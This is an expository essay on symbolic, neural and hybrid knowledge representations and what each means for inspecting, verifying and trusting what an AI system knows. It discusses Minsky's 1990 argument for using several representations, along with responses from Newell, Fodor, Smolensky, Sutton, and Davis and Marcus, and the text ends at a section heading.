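# Neural, symbolic and hybrid AI: whether one system should combine several knowledge representations, and what that means for inspecting, verifying and trusting what it knows

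## Knowledge representations, and what it means to inspect, verify or trust them

Knowledge representation is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) concerned with how a computer system stores what it knows. For the first decades of AI, most researchers wrote knowledge as symbolic expressions, such as logical formulas and rules, which a program manipulates by explicit steps. Most AI systems in wide use today are neural networks, which store what they have learned in very large collections of numbers. Hybrid, or "neurosymbolic", systems combine the two. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued in 1990 that no single form is enough and that a capable system needs several at once. Whether he was right depends partly on which systems perform best. It also depends on how well each form serves people who want to find out what a system knows, check it, and decide how far to rely on it.

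### One fact in several forms

A pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot and none in the pin. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, used this as an example of a question that sounds silly but draws on the kind of knowledge that many serious tasks need. A logician might write the fact like this:

```
∀e ∀p ∀c [ (Pin(p) ∧ Carrot(c) ∧ Stick(e, p, c)) →
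           ( ∃h (Hole(h) ∧ Makes(e, h) ∧ In(h, c))
             ∧ ¬∃k (Hole(k) ∧ Makes(e, k) ∧ In(k, p)) ) ]
```

In words, for every event e, pin p and carrot c, if e is the sticking of p into c, then e makes a hole in c and no hole in p. From this statement and the facts that one object is a pin, another is a carrot and someone has stuck the pin into the carrot, a theorem-proving program can derive by fixed rules that this made a hole in the carrot, and people can check every step.

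Exceptions cause trouble for logic. If the carrot is frozen hard enough, the pin bends instead of making a hole. A program that holds both the formula and the observation that this carrot has no new hole then holds a contradiction, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) lists this among the difficulties of using logic to store knowledge, and adds that in general no finite amount of effort is sure to find the contradiction. Logic also gives no guidance about which conclusions are worth drawing. From A, a program may legally infer "A and A", then "A and A and A", and so on without end. *What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Randall Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) uses this example to distinguish legal inference from intelligent inference.

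An if-then rule is looser, as in "IF x is sharp and rigid, AND y is soft, AND x goes into y, THEN y has a hole." A program can run such rules forward, from known facts to the rules whose conditions they match, or backward, from a question to the rules whose conclusions would answer it. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, treated diagnosis as a body of associations between symptoms and diseases. Rules are quick to apply, and new ones are easy to add. But the rule above records only an association and doesn't explain why soft things give way, so it wrongly predicts a hole in a sponge, which closes up when the pin comes out.

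Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, proposed a larger unit, the frame: a template for a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, with slots for the particulars. A frame for piercing might look like this:

```
PIERCING
  tool:    a solid object    (default: sharp, rigid, undamaged)
  target:  a solid object    (default: softer than the tool)
  result:                    (default: a hole in the target only)
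```

The defaults fill the slots before the program has examined the particular case, and better information easily replaces them. If the carrot is frozen, the program can drop "softer than the tool" and look for another result without contradicting itself. Davis and colleagues judged frames well suited to the natural world, where categories rarely have exact definitions and exceptions are common. They contrasted MYCIN with INTERNIST, which did the same kind of medical task but stored each disease as a prototype to match against the patient. A conclusion reached by default is a guess, however, and some process must first pick the right frame. Minsky admitted that he often proposed structures without specifying the processes that would use them.

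A semantic network consists of labeled links between concepts. For example, "is a" links might connect "carrot" to "root vegetable" and "root vegetable" to "soft solid", which a "pierced by" link connects to "pin". Parsnips and turnips then inherit the property of being pierced by a pin. In Davis and Marcus's example, a robin inherits the ability to fly from birds, but someone cancels that inheritance for the penguin. They listed this kind of reasoning among four areas where symbolic common sense had made substantial progress. The fact about the pin still fits awkwardly, because a link joins two things and the fact involves a pin, a carrot, an event, a hole and a condition. Categories are also less tidy outside biology. Galileo was a physicist, an astronomer, a native of Pisa and a person charged with heresy, and it is unclear which of these are categories and which are properties.

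Knowledge can also be written in plain English, as in "A pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot." Anyone can write, read or correct such a sentence, but it is hard for a program to extract the knowledge from it. Davis and Marcus imagined someone who sticks a pin in a carrot and reports that "when I pulled the pin out, it had a hole". Grammatically, "it" could be the pin. Readers choose the carrot because they already know what pins do to carrots, so a program needs something close to that fact to interpret a sentence about it. Newell observed in 1980 that people had written down both the expressions of a logic and the procedures for drawing knowledge from them, but that nobody had such procedures for natural language. Language models now supply procedures that work, though nobody has written them down.

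### How a neural network holds the same fact

A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁ … xₙ from the layer before, computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where f is a simple fixed function, and passes the result on. The numbers w and b are the network's weights, and they hold what it has learned. A training program sets them by running the network on an example, measuring the error L, and moving each weight a little in the direction that reduces L: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. It repeats this many times with more examples.

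A language model is a large network trained in this way to predict text. It turns each word or piece of a word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, passes the embeddings through its layers, and gives a probability for every possible next piece. The error is L = −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Suppose a training text reads "the pin left a hole in the carrot", and the model gives "carrot" a probability of 0.2 before seeing it. The error is about 1.6. The update shifts weights throughout the network to raise that probability. If it were 0.8, the error would be about 0.2. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and to reason.

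After training on enough text, the model answers the carrot question correctly. Its tendency to do so is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, so no single line in the model states the fact. Researchers call this a distributed representation. Nobody had to write the fact down, and the same weights also handle needles, parsnips and oddly worded questions. None of the symbolic versions above can handle all of these. But the fact is hard to find among the weights and hard to correct without changing related facts. It is even harder to show that no wording of the question will produce the wrong answer.

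### Inspecting, verifying and trusting

Inspecting a system means examining what it stores to find out what it knows. Verifying means establishing, by a reliable procedure, that a statement the system stores or produces is correct relative to stated premises. Trusting a system means relying on it with good reason, which may come from inspection, verification or a track record. These are separate questions, because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

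In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving theorems, a neural network proposes steps, and a proof checker called Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) observes that Lean guarantees the proof is correct, but the system cannot explain why it proposed a particular lemma (an intermediate result). A mathematician can therefore verify the proof and still learn almost nothing by inspecting the network that found it. Users can also give AlphaProof a new lemma, but they get little information back about its choices.

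The if-then rule about sharp and soft things is the reverse case. Anyone can inspect it in a few seconds, but it is false, as the sponge shows, and flawless inference from it will produce false conclusions. Davis and colleagues argued that such errors are unavoidable, because any description of the natural world leaves something out. Sound inference ensures only that the reasoning adds no errors of its own. Verification is therefore relative to premises. A proof checker can confirm that the hole follows from the formula, but someone still has to check the formula against real objects such as carrots.

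A good track record does not prove that a particular answer is correct. *Position*, a paper by Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) for the International Conference on Machine Learning, discusses SATNet, a network that learns to solve Sudoku puzzles from examples. SATNet solved 98.3% of test puzzles that resembled its training puzzles, with 31 to 42 digits already filled in. It solved only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34 digits filled in, although the rules were the same. Not every network does so badly on the harder puzzles; a newer one called AKOrN solved 89.5% of them, given heavy computation. But at either level of accuracy, the paper's distinction holds between accuracy, which describes a whole population of cases, and a certificate of correctness, which applies to a single answer. A user with one answer from a system that is right 99.9% of the time still cannot tell from the system alone whether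 that answer is wrong.

Sudoku solutions are easy to verify. A short program can check the rows, columns and boxes of a finished grid almost at once, however long the solution took to find. Kong and colleagues accordingly restricted their case for symbolic checking to problems where people can specify the constraints, checking takes little effort and violations have serious consequences. Scheduling often qualifies. Most common-sense reasoning, including reasoning about pins and carrots, does not, because nobody has a complete set of premises to check against. Good reasons for trusting it have to come mainly from inspection or a track record.

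### Two accounts of what it is for a machine to know something

We can inspect what a machine knows only if there is something in it to find. Whether there is depends on what knowing is, and two classic accounts of knowing imply different answers.

Newell gave his definition of knowledge in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers describe a computer at several levels (circuits, logic gates, programs), each with its own laws. Newell proposed another level above the program, the "knowledge level", where an agent has only goals, possible actions and knowledge. Its single law is the principle of rationality, which says that if an agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is then whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behavior follows from this principle. Suppose a robot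 has the goal of threading carrots on a string, and it picks up a pin and pushes it through each carrot. By this definition, the robot knows that a pin can pierce a carrot, and an observer can predict its next move without knowing how it works inside.

This account defines knowledge without reference to how it is stored. Newell wrote that logics are "in no way privileged", and named pictures, remembered scenes and texts as other structures that can carry knowledge. He also argued that no structure could simply be the knowledge. There is no preset limit to the truths about a chess position that a good player might act on, such as whether the queen can take the pawn now, next move, or if the bishop moves. A finite structure cannot list them all, so it can only generate them as needed.

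The form of a representation still matters because it affects how much computation it takes to use the knowledge. Newell's slogan was "Representation = Knowledge + Access", and the mutilated checkerboard puzzle shows why access matters. The task is to cover the 62 squares left after removing two opposite corners from a checkerboard, using dominoes that each cover two neighboring squares. A program that represents the task as all the ways of laying dominoes faces a hopeless search. A program that represents it as a count of colors can show immediately that the task is impossible, because opposite corners have the same color. Removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, but every domino covers one of each.

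Newell called his account radically incomplete. Under it, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, but no person knows all the consequences of a set of axioms. The account also leaves some choices undetermined. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess must signal her lover toward a door that hides a tiger or a door that hides her rival, and a complete list of what she knows and wants would not reveal which she chose. Applying the account to neural networks is also complicated, because its definition lets anyone ascribe knowledge to a language model whose behavior fits, but Newell held that the level below carries knowledge in symbol systems.

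The second account concerns the parts inside a system. In his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) formulated what he called the knowledge representation hypothesis. *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (Rapaport, 2004) reproduces both of his wordings. According to the fuller one, any intelligent mechanical process will have parts that outside observers naturally take as statements of what the whole process knows, and that, whatever observers make of them, "play a formal but causal and essential role in engendering the behavior". Smith found this assumption throughout the field, but he saw no reason to accept that all knowing must work this way, and he doubted even the weaker claim that somebody could build a system that knows things this way.

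The hypothesis now looks doubtful as a claim about all intelligence, given what language models do without any part that obviously meets the first condition. It is more useful as a test of one part of one system at a time. The carrot formula in a theorem prover meets both conditions, because people can read it and the program no longer derives the hole if someone deletes it. The weights of a neural network meet only the second condition. Changing enough of them changes the answers, but nobody can read "pins pierce carrots" from a list of numbers.

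A written explanation may read like a statement of what a model knows without affecting the model's answer. A language model asked why the hole is in the carrot will produce a sensible paragraph about hardness, but it might have given the same answer without that paragraph, much as a comment in a program describes what a line of code does but has no effect when the program runs. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer can have an effect, because it becomes part of the input from which the model computes the answer. Researchers can test how much the answer depends on the reasoning by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes to match.

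Inspection needs both conditions, since reading a part reveals what the machine knows only if that part also affects what the machine does. Meeting both still doesn't guarantee that the symbols refer to what a reader assumes, because in Smith's other wording the process reacts only to the "form" or "shape" of its symbols and not to their meaning. For example, a program will run just as smoothly if the symbol CARROT in its formulas actually refers to parsnips.

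### Ways to join neural and symbolic parts

Designers have found several ways to combine a network with symbolic machinery, and many systems use more than one of them.

- A network calls a tool: a language model writes a short program or a database query, ordinary software runs it, and the model continues from the result.
- A network translates a problem for a solver: in Logic-LM, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes, a language model turns a question in English into logic and a separate program does the inference.
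- A network proposes and a checker accepts or rejects, as in AlphaProof.
- Rules constrain training: the training program adds a penalty to the error whenever the network's output breaks a rule that people have written down.
- An ordinary program runs the network: this program, called a harness when it surrounds a language model, supplies the model with tools, carries out its actions and decides what happens next.

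These arrangements leave different things unverified. When a model uses a tool, it may choose the wrong one or misread the result, even if the calculation is correct. Chiatti and colleagues call both steps brittle and note that an early mistake can carry through a long sequence of calls.

The weak point in using a solver is translating the question into formulas. The solver's conclusion follows from the formulas, but they may not match the question. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), which uses a language model to turn a single plain-language description of a subject into logical constraints, identifies a key difficulty in picking out the relevant symbols and mapping them consistently to logical variables. Errors in perception can cause a similar mismatch. NeurASP, a hybrid that Kong and colleagues discuss, uses a network to read the digits of a Sudoku from images and a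 solver to complete the puzzle. Its solutions satisfy every rule for the digits the network read, so if the network mistakes a 1 for a 7, the solver may return a valid solution to a different puzzle.

Enforcing a rule through a training penalty gives the weakest assurance, because the penalty makes violations rarer but doesn't exclude them. Designers can get a firmer guarantee by enforcing the rule when the system produces its output, for instance with a final layer that gives zero probability to any answer that would break it. This works well for rules about grammar or format. For puzzles like Sudoku, where every cell constrains many others, Kong and colleagues argue that the network's design cannot provide the guarantee alone, and that a symbolic solver or checker has to handle part of the computation when the system runs.

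## Minsky's case for several representations in one system

Most of the hybrid systems just described are recent, but the argument for building them dates from a time when neural networks were small and could do little. In the late 1980s networks came back into fashion as connectionism, and the popular press treated them as rivals to symbolic AI. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, called the choice between the two "simply a wrong question". When students in the 1960s and 1970s asked him which representation was best, he would say that the field needed more research. By 1990 his answer was, "To solve really hard problems, we'll have to use several different representations."

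Minsky suspected that both camps had taken physics as their model and hoped to explain intelligence from a few assumptions. He preferred biology as a model because the brain has many specialized parts that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. His case for combining representations rests on specific weaknesses in each form, several of which involve the problem of deciding which things are similar.

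### Where each form fails

A program that knows millions of things has to find the few that are relevant to its current problem. Usually it looks for items that resemble the problem, and Minsky starts from the premise that the choice of representation determines what counts as similar. In his example, two armchairs of the same shape are equally good to sit in but may differ greatly in weight, fragility or cost. Suppose a program describes each chair by its height h and width w in centimeters, and measures the difference d between two chairs by d² = (h₁ − h₂)² + (w₁ − w₂)². Two chairs of the same height and width then have a difference of zero. If the program also includes weight in kilograms, and one chair weighs 8 and the other 40, the difference is 32. If it uses grams instead, the difference is 32,000, and any difference in height or width would barely affect the result. Someone has to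 choose the features and units, and the right choice depends on whether the user wants to sit on the chair or carry it upstairs. Minsky wrote that even a network its designers regard as neutral has an assumption about similarity built into its architecture.

A logical formula applies only to things that meet its conditions exactly, so the formula about pins and carrots yields nothing about a pin and a parsnip, or a needle and a carrot. Minsky complained that logic permits no near misses, analogies or suggestive clues. This does no harm in mathematics, where people define the world they are reasoning about. Elsewhere, he thought, "for all X, P(X)" is at best shorthand for a much looser claim, that for any X being considered in the present context, P(X) will probably help with goals like G if the program combines it with suitable methods of inference. He also objected that first-order logic,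 the usual kind, restricts how predicates can refer to one another, so a program cannot describe what its own knowledge is good for. This complaint is weaker, because logicians can get around the restriction by naming statements and treating them as objects, though the formulas become clumsy.

Programmers liked if-then rules because they could repair any failure by adding another rule. According to Minsky, this usually works well at first and then goes wrong, as each new rule becomes more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways. For example, the earlier rule that a sharp, rigid thing makes a hole in anything soft fails for sponges, so a programmer might add "IF y is springy and full of pores, THEN y has no hole." But fresh bread is soft, springy and full of pores, and a sharpened pencil does leave a hole in it. Both rules match the bread and give opposite answers. A system of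 300 rules, roughly the size Minsky gave for a typical successful commercial program, contains 44,850 pairs of rules that might conflict. The program then needs a way to tell which rule fits the case better, which is again a question of similarity.

Neural networks are good at similarity, and those of 1990 could already recognize some patterns from noisy or incomplete input, but they had trouble with structure. A network that merely detects features will produce the same list, "red, blue, square, circle", for a red square beside a blue circle and for a blue square beside a red circle. To tell the scenes apart, it has to assign each feature to the right object, and Minsky did not expect a uniform network to manage this without additional architecture. Nested structures raise a similar problem. To understand "the book that the girl Jack met wrote", a system must put aside one unfinished clause,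 process another, and then return to the first. If both clauses use the same hardware and the network has no short-term memory, processing one destroys the record of the other. Minsky also repeated an argument from the epilogue to *Perceptrons*, his book with Seymour Papert, that the more closely the parts of a network interact, the fewer separate things it can do at once.

This part of the argument is the most dated. Nearly all language models now use the transformer, a design that keeps the recent text available at every step and computes which earlier words matter to each word. A model that reasons in writing can also store partial results in the text and return to them. These are forms of short-term memory, which Minsky had said networks needed. His description of uniform networks therefore fits those of his own time better than today's, and it is debatable whether the change refutes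 him or follows his advice.

### "Mary gave Jack the book"

If every form has its own weaknesses, a system limited to one of them has nowhere to turn when that form fails. Minsky's remedy was to hold the same situation in several forms at once. He claimed that anyone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" will, without noticing, produce many kinds of thought:

- a picture of the scene
- a sense of the postures and of how the book feels in the hand
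- a script for what usually happens when someone gives something
- the roles of giver, receiver and gift
- the social motives of the two people
- default assumptions about Mary, Jack and the book
- expectations about what came before and what will follow

Each of these helps with different questions. The script implies that Jack now has the book, while the picture and the sense of touch help someone judge whether he could hold it in one hand. If the listener hears in the next sentence that Jack returned the book on Friday, they have to drop the default assumption that it belonged to him, but they can keep the picture and the roles and switch to a script for lending.

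To handle the switching, Minsky wanted managers, parts of the system that run several representations in parallel and move to another when one breaks down or gets stuck. He had sketched some mechanisms in his 1980s book *The Society of Mind*. One, the "polyneme", would activate corresponding slots in different representations, so that "Jack" in the picture and "Jack" in the script would refer to the same boy. Under his "Principle of Non-Compromise", when two pieces of knowledge conflict, the system should ignore both and consult some independent part. For the pencil and the bread, it might drop both rules and recall what happened the last time someone poked a loaf.

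Minsky labeled these ideas about the mind as conjectures. They leave open how a manager would detect that a representation had failed, which is often the hard part. A program can try another representation when the first gives no answer, but it has no obvious reason to switch after a confident wrong answer. Running several representations in parallel helps here only if they make different mistakes, so that disagreement between them can serve as a warning.

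### Opacity in networks and in formulas

Minsky called the "Problem of Opacity" the most serious limitation of networks. He wrote that the knowledge in a network's numerical coefficients is "not accessible outside that net", and he was mainly concerned with access by other parts of the same system. A network may have learned which objects pierce which others, but if no identifiable part of it represents hardness, a planner elsewhere in the system cannot get the concept of hardness from it to work out how to crack a nut. He thought opacity would eventually hamper the network's own learning too, because when knowledge has no distinct parts, it is hard to tell which part contributed to a success or to form a new hypothesis by changing an old one.

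Minsky doubted that even human brains had solved the problem. He suspected that some parts of the brain get around it by learning to predict what other parts do, mostly by watching them from outside "as though they were like miniature scientists". A model learned this way can be useful and still be wrong, and he added that the insights people gain from examining their own minds are rarely genuine. The same would presumably hold for a machine built to his plan. It might contain a readable account of one of its networks, but the account would be another part's guess, and the network would behave the same way if the guess were wrong. In Smith's terms, people could read the account, but it would play no essential role in the behavior it described. Minsky expected incomprehensible representations at every level of a mind and thought they often wouldn't be worth analyzing. His argument for several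 representations concerns how to make machines capable, and it doesn't show that people could inspect the result.

People quote his remarks on networks more often than his next point, which is that symbolic systems become opaque too. His example uses four statements, A, B, C and D, each of which may be true or false:

```
A ∨ B ∨ C ∨ D
AB ∨ AC ∨ AD ∨ BC ∨ BD ∨ CD
ABC ∨ ABD ∨ ACD ∨ BCD
```

The sign ∨ means "or", and letters side by side mean "and". Suppose A and B are true while C and D are false. The top formula is true because A is true, and the middle one because A and B both are. The bottom one is false, since every one of its terms includes C or D. More generally, the formulas state that at least one, at least two and at least three of the four statements are true. Minsky proposed writing them as S(1), S(2) and S(3). (He defined S(n) as "n of S's arguments" being true, which matches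 the formulas only if it means at least n.)

The long notation is also misleading about which formulas are alike. The three formulas share no terms, although their meanings differ only by a number. Removing the term CD from the middle formula leaves five of its six terms, so the result looks almost identical. But it no longer treats the four statements alike, because it is false when only C and D are true. In Minsky's short notation, the similarity of the original three is obvious, and no single S(n) expresses the altered formula.

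The long form also grows very quickly. "At least 10 of these 20 statements are true" is S(10) in the short notation but takes 184,756 terms in the long one. Every term is a symbolic expression with an exact meaning, and a program could reason from the whole formula without error, but a person reading it term by term would be unlikely to notice that it was about counting. Programs often convert knowledge into uniform expressions like these because they are simpler to process. Knowledge can therefore be fully symbolic and mechanically checkable but nearly useless for inspection.

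Minsky concluded that representations at both extremes lose intermediate-level concepts. In the Boolean case, the missing concept is "how many are true". In a frame for piercing, it might be "softer than the tool". Such concepts can get lost among a network's weights, which mean nothing individually, or among a formula's thousands of terms, which mean very little. He thought the loss would go unnoticed on easy problems but matter on hard ones, because people usually understand a complicated situation by analogy, and analogies relate parts of about this size. If he was right, someone who wants to inspect a system can learn more from the size and meaning of its parts than from whether it is called "symbolic".

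### The prediction that uniform networks would stall

Because of this opacity, Minsky predicted that networks with a uniform, distributed structure might work well up to a point, but that their learning would slow down and beyond a certain complexity they would be unable to solve problems. "For all we know at the present time", he added, the scale at which such systems fail might be large enough for every practical purpose. That would have been enough for his own theory, since he thought most parts of a mind could be small networks, each little more than a toy.

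Networks have since grown by many orders of magnitude and are still improving, and nobody has observed the stall Minsky predicted. He gave no scale, so this doesn't strictly refute his prediction, but it does count against his reason for it. He expected distributed learning to suffer because it is hard to assign credit without distinct hypotheses. The training method described earlier assigns credit to each weight through the derivative ∂L/∂w, without needing hypotheses that anyone could state, and it has kept working at sizes nobody could have tried in 1990.

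Minsky predicted that learning would stall unless the network could "crystallize its knowledge into lucid representations" of new concepts and structures. He seems to have assumed that designers would have to supply that ability. Researchers have since found some symbol-like structure inside trained networks, which suggests that training can produce such structure without designers building it in. If successful networks generally form intermediate concepts, the prediction does not apply to them, and his claim that hard problems require such concepts could still be true. Opacity would then be a problem mainly for people, who have to find those concepts among the weights.

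### Whether the symbolic forms are really different

An objection older than the essay is that the symbolic forms were never as varied as they looked. Minsky named eleven kinds of representation, nine or so of them symbolic. In *The Logic of Frames* (1979), the AI researcher Patrick Hayes had argued that frames, Minsky's own invention, were for the most part first-order logic in a new notation, a judgment that *Frame-Based Systems* quotes in its account of how researchers gave frames a precise meaning. The translation is easy to carry out for much of the piercing frame. The frame becomes a predicate, and each slot becomes a relation:

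```
∀e [ Piercing(e) → ∃t ∃y ( Tool(e, t) ∧ Solid(t)
                           ∧ Target(e, y) ∧ Solid(y) ) ]
```

This states that every piercing has a solid tool and a solid target. The defaults are harder to translate, because in standard logic a new premise, such as that a carrot is frozen, never removes an old conclusion. Logicians responded with "nonmonotonic" logics, in which some conclusions hold only until contrary information arrives. *Frame-Based Systems* describes how researchers used these logics to define inheritance with exceptions formally, adding preferences that depend on how the categories are connected. A typical preference favors the more specific category, so information about penguins overrides information about birds.

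Hayes was therefore largely right about what frames can express, especially if we extend logic to accommodate them. The choice between frames and formulas still matters because it affects how easily a program can get at its knowledge, as in Newell's slogan "Representation = Knowledge + Access". A frame keeps the facts about piercing together, so a program can fetch them in one step, whereas the same facts may be scattered through a long list of formulas. This supports a more modest version of Minsky's case, in which different representations provide different ways to get at knowledge, rather than each holding knowledge the others cannot.

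Accessing knowledge can take a great deal of computation, as Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman showed in the mid-1980s. They studied small frame languages that can describe, for example, a person who has at least one friend, or a person all of whose friends are doctors. The question was whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. In their simpler language, a program can always answer in time at most proportional to the square of the descriptions' length. Adding a single operator that narrows a relation, as in "a person all of whose *rich* friends are doctors", makes the question co-NP-hard, so no program can answer every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. For full first-order logic, no program can settle every question in finite time.

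Reasoning in a more expressive language can take more computation because the language lets people leave things unsaid. A simple database can record that Jack has the book. Logic can also record that either Jack or Bill has it, without specifying which, and a program that reasons from this may have to consider both cases. Twenty independent statements of this kind allow more than a million combinations. Levesque and Brachman concluded that no language is best overall, because each trades off how much it can express against how much computation reasoning takes.

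This supports Minsky in one respect. A single symbolic language cannot be fully expressive and also guarantee quick answers, so a designer has good reason to keep a restricted language for routine questions and a richer one for the rest. But the result covers only symbolic languages, so it gives no reason to add a neural network. It also concerns the worst case, and Minsky complained that worst-case theories overemphasize versions of problems that cause less difficulty in practice. Instead of adding a second language, a designer can keep one expressive language and let the program give up on questions that take too long, provided users can accept that some questions will go unanswered. If they need a guaranteed answer every time, the restricted language is safer.

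### Whether networks are a separate form at all

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn, posed a deeper threat to the idea of combining neural and symbolic representations. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. A tourist who memorizes one of these sentences from a phrase book, by contrast, may have no idea how to say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that speakers of a language can understand both because the sentences consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They concluded that because thought is systematic in the same way, thoughts must also have parts, and mental processes must respond to how those parts fit together.

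Fodor and Pylyshyn held that networks could not supply this. One proposal at the time was to represent John's loving the girl by switching on units for "John-as-agent", "loves" and "the-girl-as-patient". But "John-as-agent" and "John-as-patient" are then separate units with no more in common than any other two, and a network could have one without the other. If a network has no structured representations, it cannot explain why thought is systematic. If it does have them, and its processes respond to that structure, it is a symbolic system that happens to run on a network, just as a program may run on a particular make of computer. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks in that role. They also allowed that networks might handle some tasks by themselves, probably those that amount to statistical inference, but doubted that such tasks made up much of thinking.

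If they were right, Minsky would have little to combine. The neural and symbolic accounts would mostly describe one system at different levels, and all of the explanation would come from the symbolic account.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected the view of networks as "mere implementation" of symbolic programs. He agreed that networks and symbolic computers can simulate each other, but he thought this didn't settle at which level thinking can be described completely and exactly. In the networks he favored, a concept such as "cup" is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Exact laws hold for the units, but statements about concepts, including rules such as "cups hold liquid", describe the network's behavior only approximately. A program that implements a symbolic rule, by contrast, obeys the rule exactly.

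He went on to answer the point about structure as well. In his later scheme a network multiplies the list of numbers for "John" by a list for the role "lover", does the same for "the girl" and the role "beloved", and adds the results:

v = John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ beloved

Here ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. If the lists for the roles are suitably independent, a further multiplication recovers who fills each role. The same numbers for John also serve for "the girl loves John", so the two thoughts share their parts. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that parts an analyst can recover from a sum need not cause anything the network does. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still maintained nearly a decade later that the scheme failed, and neither side persuaded the other.

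Language models handle "Mary gave Jack the book" and "Jack gave Mary the book" equally well, so it is no longer plausible that neural networks cannot behave systematically. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a network might behave systematically with or without structured parts, and researchers have to look inside it to find out which.

If exact laws hold only for a network's units, as Smolensky argued, then any summary of the network in familiar concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. This limits inspection whether or not he was right about psychology. But he noted that when knowledge is stated in language, many people can access it, different people can check whether a conclusion follows, and a novice can apply it with very little experience of the subject. He thought this was why science and law rely on written rules, and that an expert's intuition had none of these properties.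 That suggests a division of labor close to Minsky's, in which networks supply the skill and symbols supply the knowledge that people need to share and check.

### Whether built-in knowledge is worth the effort

Later experience with computing produced a different kind of objection. In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that make use of computation have beaten the alternatives over 70 years of AI research, "and by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case building in human knowledge makes sense. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project lasts, far more computation becomes available, and general methods can use it. Sutton gave the example of chess, where many researchers had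 tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search.

Sutton wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. Minsky took a similar view in his essay, but he concluded that engineers would have to assemble a mind from many specialized parts. Sutton thought engineers could never finish that job and should build only methods that can discover the complexity for themselves.

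Minsky had considered this possibility. He wrote that some advocates of networks might hope to build "one single, huge net" that could learn everything by itself. He granted that this was possible in principle, because evolution had produced the human brain through such a search. But evolution had needed a billion years and an immense number of lives, and he thought it unrealistic to count on repeating that. On this point, later developments support Sutton. Language models acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text with far fewer resources than evolution needed, partly because people had already written that knowledge down. Minsky had forecast "huge pre-programmed reservoirs of commonsense knowledge". Such reservoirs now exist, but they were built by training, which Davis and Marcus still thought an unpromising route in 2015.

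The lesson, however, is that handwritten expertise lost, not that networks beat symbols. The 1997 chess program searched through explicit positions according to explicit rules, so its central representation was symbolic. A proof checker contains the rules of logic and hardly any knowledge of how to find proofs, and it becomes more useful as computation gets cheaper, because a network can then propose more proofs for it to test. Sutton's argument gives no reason to leave out the checker, but it does give a reason to distrust plans in which experts write down how each part of a mind should think.

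His argument is also about performance, whereas Minsky had another reason for wanting many parts. He noted that the search that produced the human brain also produced superstition, obsession with inappropriate goals, and an inability to handle exceptions to rules. He expected artificial minds to have similar bugs, so he wanted several parts of the system to supervise each of the others, with "watchers to watch each watcher" so that none gained too much control. More computation may make a single large network better at its tasks, but the network still needs something outside it to catch its mistakes.

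## Davis and Marcus's critique of statistical common sense, and how later models did

The statistical methods that Davis and Marcus criticized in 2015 were cruder than today's language models. Programs such as Google Translate used statistics on which words tend to occur near each other in very large collections of text. Davis and Marcus called these statistics a "distant proxy" for common sense. They illustrated the point with a small test and explained why they expected common sense to stay hard to automate by any method.

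### The translation test

German has separate words for two senses of "working": *arbeitet* means "labors" and *funktioniert* means "functions correctly". On June 9, 2015, Davis and Marcus gave Google Translate four sentences:

| English sentence | German verb | Right sense? |
|---|---|---|
| The electrician is working. | arbeitet | yes |
| The telephone is working. | funktioniert | yes |
| The electrician that came to fix the telephone is working. | funktioniert | no |
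| The telephone on the desk is working. | arbeitet | no |

They explained that the program got the short sentences right because the German words for "electrician" and "laboring" often appear close together in its texts, as do the words for "telephone" and "function correctly". Adding a few words swapped the senses, so the translations had the electrician functioning properly and the telephone laboring. In the third sentence, "telephone" is also nearer to the verb than "electrician" is, which fits this explanation. The fourth is harder to explain this way, because the noun nearest the verb is "desk", and desks don't labor either.

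Davis and Marcus inferred that a statistical stand-in for common sense can work in a simple case and fail in a more complex one. They added that nobody should expect a program to resolve ambiguity with full reliability unless it deeply understands the text and its subject. Four sentences are slim evidence for that. They show that one program, when tested, had no general grasp of which sense goes with which subject, but not whether a better statistical method could acquire one. The transformer, a better method that came later, can relate a verb to its subject across many intervening words, and current language models translate all four sentences correctly.

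Davis and Marcus had warned that the example would become outdated, and it has held up less well than their complaint that the program was inconsistent. In a note, they observed that the same query could give different results minutes apart, and that a seemingly trivial change to a sentence could alter how the program resolved an ambiguity.

### Five obstacles

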